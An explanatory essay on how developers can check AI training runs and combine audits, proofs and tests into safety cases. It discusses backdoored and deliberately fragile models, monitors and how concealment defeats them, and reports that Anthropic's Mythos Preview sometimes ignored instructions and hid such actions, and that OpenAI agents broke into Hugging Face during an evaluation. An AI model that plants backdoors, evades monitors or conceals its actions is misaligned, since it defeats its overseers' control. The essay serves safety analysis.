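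The argument from finite testing applies to procedures that only test the model on inputs, but a procedure that reads the weights can sometimes prove a fact about infinitely many inputs. For example, if the last step of a network replaces every negative number with zero, its output can never be negative. The results about computational difficulty come from earlier work and are better supported, but they concern procedures that must handle every network. A developer needs to check only one network, and could choose a design that makes this easier.

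More limited certificates are still possible, and Agarwal describes the drawbacks of each. Exact solvers can prove simple properties of moderately sized networks, but their running time grows exponentially in the worst case. Restricting a certificate to inputs within fixed bounds doesn't guarantee a fast check, because the problem is NP-complete even then. Statistical testing is fast but can't rule out a low failure rate, such as 0.1% after 3,000 tests without a failure. All of these methods require the developer to state the property precisely. A limit on the dose that a medical program recommends is precise enough to check, but Agarwal argues that nobody has a comparably precise definition of alignment as a whole.

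A certificate can also give a warning sign instead of a proof. In *Certification of Machine Learning Models via Directional Sharpness*, Tan, Gascón and colleagues (2026) repeatedly nudge a finished model's weights in directions that raise its loss on small batches of training data, and measure how sharply the loss rises. Large or unstable rises suggest that the model will do worse on new data. In their experiments, this measure reliably flagged overfitted and backdoored models, even when test accuracy did not.

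A provider can prove the result without revealing the training data. For the image classifier VGG-11, the proof took 89 minutes, while proving every training step would have taken an estimated 13.5 years. However, Tan and colleagues assume that someone has authenticated the training data, so the guarantee does not cover a provider who can substitute another dataset. The link between the measure and performance on new data is also mainly empirical. Under the assumptions of the white-box theorem, no efficient measure can expose every backdoor.

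### Models that will be updated

Two models that give identical answers can behave very differently after the same update. For example, a network that multiplies its input $x$ by two weights in turn outputs $x$ whether the weights are 1 and 1 or 10 and 0.1, so no test of inputs and outputs can tell the two versions apart.

Now suppose the developer trains both networks on one example with $x = 1$, where the loss rises at a rate of 1 as the output grows. Each weight's gradient then equals the other weight. With a learning rate of 0.01, the weights of 1 and 1 both become 0.99, and the network outputs about $0.98x$. The network with weights of 10 and 0.1 ends up with 9.999 and 0, so it outputs 0 for every input.

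*Hair-Trigger Alignment* (Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version. If a model gives none of the responses on a forbidden list, then under mild conditions someone can rearrange its weights so that all its answers stay the same, but one gradient update on harmless data makes it give a forbidden response. Even unlimited black-box testing before the update can't rule this out. According to a short summary by Bakman and colleagues, a layer with $h$ hidden units can conceal up to $h-1$ forbidden responses this way.

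They also trained language models to behave safely at first and badly after one update. The table shows how often the original and fragile versions of Llama-3.2-3B, a model with about 3 billion parameters, responded safely to harmful requests from AdvBench, a standard test. Each update was a single training step on ordinary data. They had trained the fragile version using one fixed set of 32 examples from Alpaca, a collection of general instructions.

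| Data used for the update | Original model | Fragile model |
|---|---|---|
| No update | 97.5% | 95.4% |
| The same Alpaca examples | 97.3% | 8.5% |
| Other Alpaca examples | 97.3% | 9.4% |
| Dolly, another instruction collection | 98.7% | 22.3% |
| GSM8K, a set of mathematics problems | 97.5% | 92.3% |

The effect was much weaker with the mathematics problems, which differ most from the data used to create it. It also did not appear when the researchers used a learning rate ten times smaller. They produced the fragility on purpose and do not claim that ordinary training produces it. Unlike the models in the theorem, these fragile models did not behave exactly like the originals, so a broader test might have exposed them. But an attacker who knows the test can include its questions in the training.

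A developer who controls the update can apply it first and then test the resulting model on new inputs. If the developer in the delegated run adds a final round of safety training after the weights come back, 3,000 clean tests on the delivered weights give no limit on the failure rate of the released model, so it has to run the tests again after the last update. If customers will fine-tune the model on their own data, the developer can test it after some likely updates, but those tests don't cover other updates.

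## Combining the checks into one argument

The developer in the delegated run now has a theorem, several audits and some test results, none of which is enough on its own to decide whether to release the model. To combine them, the developer needs a probability for each thing that could have gone wrong. When every part of the process has to work, the developer adds these probabilities. When several checks cover the same part, the developer can multiply the chances that each one misses a fault, but only if the checks miss faults independently, which they often don't.

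### Adding the failure probabilities

Suppose the theorem allows a 1% chance of an unacceptable model even after a faithful run. After the audits, the developer puts the chance that the label errors exceed the theorem's tolerance at 2%, the chance of a serious reward fault at 5% and the chance of a wrong computation at 5%. The model can be unacceptable only if at least one of these four things happened, so

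$$\Pr[\text{unacceptable model}] \le 0.01 + 0.02 + 0.05 + 0.05 = 0.13$$

This is the earlier argument about rare deviations, applied to each part of the process. It holds regardless of how the failures are related. If they were independent, the chance of at least one would be 12.4%, so assuming independence would barely lower the figure from 13%. If they overlapped as much as possible, the chance would be 5%. A developer who doesn't know how they are related should report 13%.

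The 2% for labels is the chance that there are more errors than the theorem allows, or that they fall in worse places than it allows, not the share of labels that are wrong. If the theorem allows 23 wrong comparisons and an audit suggests there are about 1,000, this chance is close to 100% and the sum is useless.

The sum counts anything missing from the list as zero, such as the chance that a provider delivers the wrong file. It also helps the developer decide where to spend money. A better proof that halved the theorem's 1% would lower the total only to 12.5%, while halving the chance of a reward fault would lower it to 10.5%.

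### From detection rate to belief

The probability that a run that passes an audit is faithful depends partly on how common faulty runs are, so an audit that catches 95% of faulty runs does not make a passing run 95% likely to be faithful. Suppose 100 of 1,000 runs deviate from their specifications, and the audit catches 95 of them and misses 5. If all 900 faithful runs pass, 905 runs pass in total, and about 0.6% of them are faulty. If 500 runs deviate, the audit misses 25, and about 5% of the runs that pass are faulty. If 900 deviate, about 31% of the runs that pass are faulty.

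In general, if $q$ is the chance of a deviation before the audit and $d$ is the share of deviations it catches,

$$\Pr[\text{deviation} \mid \text{pass}] = \frac{q(1-d)}{q(1-d) + (1-q)}$$

False alarms make a failed audit much weaker evidence of a deviation but barely affect how much a pass can be trusted. If the audit also rejects 10% of faithful runs, then at $q = 10\%$ a run that passes still has about a 0.6% chance of having deviated, but only about half of the rejected runs deviated.

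A single detection rate can also hide poor detection of the faults that matter most. Suppose there is a 9% chance that the provider skipped 500 updates to save money and a 1% chance that it deliberately altered one update. Replaying 1% of the updates catches the skipping 99.3% of the time but the alteration only 1% of the time. After a clean replay, the chance of skipping is below 0.1%, while the chance of an alteration is still about 1%. The total risk has fallen from 10% to just over 1%, and nearly all of the remaining risk comes from deliberate alteration.

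The value of $q$ has to come from evidence other than the audit. For honest mistakes, the developer can look at earlier runs. But even if thorough audits of 20 similar runs found no serious deviation, the developer could be 95% confident only that fewer than about 14% of such runs contain one. For reward code, the public record suggests a high starting value for $q$, since Anthropic and OpenAI each found faults that had affected several models.

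Anthropic used its record with earlier models as evidence about Claude Mythos Preview. None of those models had shown signs of consistently pursuing hidden harmful goals after release, which suggests the company's training process tends not to produce such goals. Anthropic gave this argument less weight than before because Mythos Preview was a larger jump in capability than earlier releases. It also acknowledged that deliberately corrupted training data could make Mythos Preview an exception.

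Developers have no useful record of how often sabotage happens. A developer can ask who had access and who stood to gain, then try several values of $q$. If an audit that catches 95% of deviations finds none, a starting probability of 1% falls to about 0.05%, and one of 20% falls to about 1.2%. If the developer would release the model at one of these final probabilities but not the other, the decision depends mainly on a judgement about people, which the developer should state openly.

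### One fault that defeats several checks

A second audit is much less useful if it misses the same faults as the first. Dung and Mai give the example of ten safeguards that each fail 10% of the time. If they fail independently, all ten fail together once in 10 billion cases. If they always fail together, the chance is 10%, the same as with a single safeguard.

Even a small shared blind spot sets a lower limit on the share of deviations that a set of audits will miss. Suppose each of two audits misses 5% of deviations, including a 1% that no audit of this type can detect. Together they miss about 1.2%, compared with 0.25% if all their misses were independent. Ten such audits would still miss 1%. Adding a weaker audit of a different type could help more. If it independently caught 70% of the remaining deviations, it would reduce the 1% to 0.3%. Dung and Mai similarly recommend often prioritising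 methods that fail in different conditions, even if those methods are less reliable on their own.

In the delegated run, the engineer who wrote the reward code might also write the program that audits it, and misread the specification both times. Labellers, graders and monitors might all rely on the same language model and share its mistakes. Developers can also weaken several checks at once to save time or money. Dung and Mai call what developers give up to make a system safe a "safety tax", and argue that many alignment methods can fail together if developers are unwilling to accept it. If the release date is close, a manager might shorten the label recheck, the inspection of episodes and the replay in the same week.

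### A safety case based on debate

Developers can set out all of this in a safety case, which *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) defines as an organised argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular deployment. Safety-critical industries have long used such arguments. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), Feakins, Habli and Morgan apply methods from those industries to AI and criticise the safety case sketches that alignment researchers have produced so far.

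One of these sketches relies on a training guarantee. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), from the UK AI Security Institute, published *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*. It concerns an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage the work, for example by reporting false results. The developer trains the agent through debate to make it honest, and continues to train it after deployment. The argument rests on four claims:

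| Claim | What supports it | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| The agent has become good at debate | Training that explores enough strategies | A way to show that no much better strategy remains undiscovered |
| An agent that is good at debate is mostly honest | The debate theorems | Evidence that real arguments are stable and that judges rarely err on the questions debaters choose |
| The agent stays honest during deployment | Continued training | Evidence that later training keeps working as tasks change |
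| The deployment can tolerate some errors | Limits on what the agent does | A separate argument for each use |

Buhl and colleagues present this as a sketch with open research problems, not as a case a developer could use today. The first claim is probably the hardest to support. In the earlier worked example, confirming that training had come close enough to the equilibrium would have taken more than 100 million debates.

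The first and third claims also depend on how faithfully the developer carries out the training. Continued training can introduce a new error every time the weights change. If each month adds a 1% chance of a serious undetected deviation, the chance of at least one within a year could be as high as 12%. The developer therefore has to keep checking labels, rewards and updates for as long as the agent is in use.

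The fourth claim allows the others to be weaker, but only for some kinds of work. A project that repeats every important experiment may still reach the right conclusion even if 5% of an agent's answers are dishonest. The same rate would be unacceptable if a single false answer could disable a security system.

### OpenAI's safety cases for training

In September 2026, two months after OpenAI agents broke into the model-hosting company Hugging Face during an evaluation, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. Ideally these would be full safety cases, but OpenAI calls that an "aspirational north star" and doubts that AI can easily match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power, because new behaviour emerges at each level of capability.

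The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes the proposed measures. AI agents and people would both review the training data. Graders would penalise attempts to exploit a task but would not see the model's chain of thought. Developers would track how often models recognise that they are being tested, and set limits that block further progress. They would record what agents did in logs that nobody can edit. A live monitor would alert a person on call and pause the run if it detected dangerous behaviour. The guidelines apply only to reinforcement learning, not to deployment.

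Several of these measures would narrow the execution gap. Hiding the chain of thought from graders addresses a fault that has already occurred at OpenAI, and permanent records would help auditors reconstruct a run. To turn these measures into a safety argument, a developer would still need to estimate how often each one fails and say how much error the safety claim can tolerate.

By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reported that the company had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model could move from one stage to the next. It also acknowledged that OpenAI could not yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm. During training, the company depends more on monitoring and on isolated environments without live internet access. These measures can protect against a badly trained model without any theorem about its training. However, OpenAI said the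 Hugging Face incident had shown why it should not rely on isolation alone.

The company has invited outsiders to examine part of its evidence. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the independent assessors. thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the four claims that Apollo will assess:

- Training did not incentivise the model to subvert its developers' intentions.
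- Strong evaluations and adversarial tests do not elicit subversion.
- Models have not attempted subversion during internal use.
- The reasoning behind any subversion would be detectable.

The second and third claims depend partly on the fourth, so the four claims are not separate layers of evidence. If a model can plan subversion without revealing it in its reasoning, testers and monitors are both more likely to miss it. Accidental grading of the chain of thought could therefore weaken several claims at once, though OpenAI found no clear loss of monitorability after its own grading errors.

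Apollo's team of six will work inside OpenAI for four months, with access to training data, unreleased models and records of changes made during training. It will publish two reports, which will identify any questions it couldn't assess. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. The blogger thezvi welcomes the project but argues that it falls short of chief executive Sam Altman's pledge to give evaluators the same access as employees. Limits on access affect the calculation above because an auditor who sees only part of the record will catch a smaller share of deviations.

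### Why Anthropic rated the risk as very low

In its April 2026 risk update for Mythos Preview, Anthropic said it had found errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes, and that this standard of rigour would be insufficient for more capable models. It still judged the overall risk from the model's own misaligned actions to be "very low, but higher than for previous models".

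To cause harm, the model would have to attempt a harmful action and succeed despite monitoring and security. Anthropic had moderate confidence that Mythos Preview would not make such an attempt. It found no sign of consistent hidden goals and believed that the worst kinds of misalignment would leave traces in the training data. An early version of Mythos Preview also scored each training task from 0 to 100 for how strongly it might encourage the model to seek power. No task scored above 18, and staff found nothing concerning in those that scored above 5.

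The assessment did find that Mythos Preview sometimes ignored its instructions to get around a technical obstacle. In fewer than 0.0002% of responses, it was dishonest about such actions or tried to make them harder to notice. When Anthropic first deployed the model internally, it did not know how risky this behaviour was. Its monitoring during training had found only loosely similar behaviour, and the company thinks most of the problem came from accidental generalisation that would leave no direct evidence in training.

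For the second part, Anthropic considered six ways that the model could contribute to serious harm, such as inserting hidden vulnerabilities into code or poisoning the training data of later models. It listed 21 factors that reduce these risks and rated 11 as moderate, 10 as weak, and none as strong. The conclusion therefore depends on how well the factors work together.

Some of the checks share a premise. Anthropic doubts that Mythos Preview concealed bad goals during the assessment, because it thinks the model is not good enough at keeping secrets. For a similar reason, it expects monitoring to catch most serious misconduct. If the model is better at concealment than it appeared in tests, both parts of the argument are weaker. The accidental grading of chains of thought may have affected this ability, so a single training fault could have weakened both.

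Suppose there is a 2% chance that the model would attempt something harmful, and monitoring misses 10% of attempts by ordinary models. Multiplying these gives a 0.2% risk of an undetected attempt. But a harmful model that has already deceived the alignment assessment is probably unusually good at concealment. If monitoring misses half of such a model's attempts, the risk is 1%.

Other factors don't depend on the model's honesty. People still review important results and code, and Anthropic says it doesn't trust Claude with any critical part of its research without such review. A human reviewer can reject bad work whatever the model intended, although subtle sabotage may look like an ordinary mistake. Anthropic also never based its conclusion on a proof that required faithful training, so one execution error doesn't invalidate the whole argument. The errors should still lower confidence in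 the conclusion, particularly for deliberate backdoors, which Anthropic says are especially hard to catch.

### How much weight a proof deserves

Some researchers want safety arguments to rely much more on proof. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes a framework with three components. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier then proves that, according to the world model, the system meets the specification, or puts an upper limit on the probability that it doesn't.

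For an insulin pump, for example, the world model would predict a patient's blood sugar after each dose, and the safety specification would set a minimum level. The verifier might prove that the chance of blood sugar falling below this level is at most one in a million per day.

Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, objects that such a proof applies to the mathematical model and nobody can prove that the model matches the physical world. If there is a 5% chance that the world model is seriously wrong, adding the proof's one-in-a-million limit gives a total limit of 5.0001% on the probability of failure, almost all of it from the world model.

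Supporters can reply that a world model doesn't have to be exact. It could allow for patients who respond to insulin anywhere from half to twice as strongly as average, and the proof would cover everyone in that range. Because the premise is explicit, the pump can also check it during use and switch to a safe default if readings fall outside the predicted range. Ordinary tests give no comparable warning when their assumptions stop holding.

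This reply is convincing for an insulin pump, but much less so for an AI system that writes software or advises governments. Nobody knows a reliable range for how people and institutions will respond to such a system. A world model broad enough to include every plausible response might make it impossible to prove that any useful action is safe. A capable system may also search for high-scoring plans and find ones that the world model wrongly rates as safe. The model's errors would then do as much harm as errors chosen by an adversary.

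Dung and Mai add that, in practice, provably safe systems may perform too poorly for anyone to use them. They also discuss a newer proposal, Scientist AI, which Bengio (one of Dalrymple's co-authors) and colleagues published in 2025. Scientist AI would explain observations and answer questions with explicit uncertainty, but would not pursue goals of its own. It could act as a safeguard for other AI systems.

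Scientist AI partly addresses Dickson's objection because it would weigh many theories about the world instead of relying on one. But the plan is to train neural networks to approximate this weighing. Any guarantee would therefore depend on how closely the trained networks match the ideal, which is the problem Hubinger raised about Cohen's imitation theorem.

Proofs deserve the most weight when their premises are narrow and someone can check them directly. A proof that a program added the right amount of noise needs far fewer assumptions about the outside world than a proof that an AI system will not harm society. The least certain assumption limits how much confidence a proof can provide.

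### A verdict on the delegated run

Suppose the developer has found a theorem that tolerates up to 5% random label errors and limits the chance of an unacceptable model to 1%. The audits found no fault outside this tolerance. The developer estimates the remaining risks as follows:

| Possible fault | Chance before the audits | Share the audits would catch | Chance after clean audits |
|---|---|---|---|
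| Label errors exceed the tolerance | 10% | 80% | About 2% |
| The reward code departed from its specification | 50% | 95% | About 5% |
| The provider altered one update | 5% | 1% | About 5% |

With the theorem's own 1%, the total is 13%. The developer was willing to accept 3%, so it can't accept the original claim.

More auditing would help, but perhaps not enough. Having an unrelated provider repeat the full training might reduce the chance of an undetected alteration to 0.5%. A new test of the reward code, written by someone who has not seen the code, might catch 80% of the remaining faults and leave a 1% chance that a fault goes undetected. The total would then be just under 5%, mainly because of the labels and the chance of failure the theorem allows.

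Retraining isn't justified yet either, because the audits haven't found a fault to correct. A second run under the same conditions would have the same 13% limit. If the developer discovered that 60% of the labels on medicines were wrong, it would have to correct the labels, retrain the reward model and repeat all 200,000 episodes, since the faulty reward model had scored every one of them. If a fault were confined to the last 100 updates, and the developer had verified the saved state before update 9,901, it could repeat only those 100 updates.

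That leaves a weaker claim, which the developer can support by testing the finished model. Suppose the model passes 3,000 independent tests that closely resemble its intended use. A model with a failure rate of 0.1% or more would pass them all at most 5% of the time. If there was at most a 13% chance before testing that the model was this bad, and good models always pass, then passing every test lowers that chance to at most about 0.7%.

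The tests provide no such reassurance about a backdoor with a secret trigger. If the theorem's definition of an unacceptable model includes backdoors, the limit for them is still about 13%, and if it does not, there is no limit. The developer should therefore accept the model only with the weaker claim that it probably fails on fewer than 1 in 1,000 requests of the tested kinds, but that the evidence does not rule out hidden behaviour. On that basis, the model could draft documents that a person checks before use, but it should not approve payments on its own.
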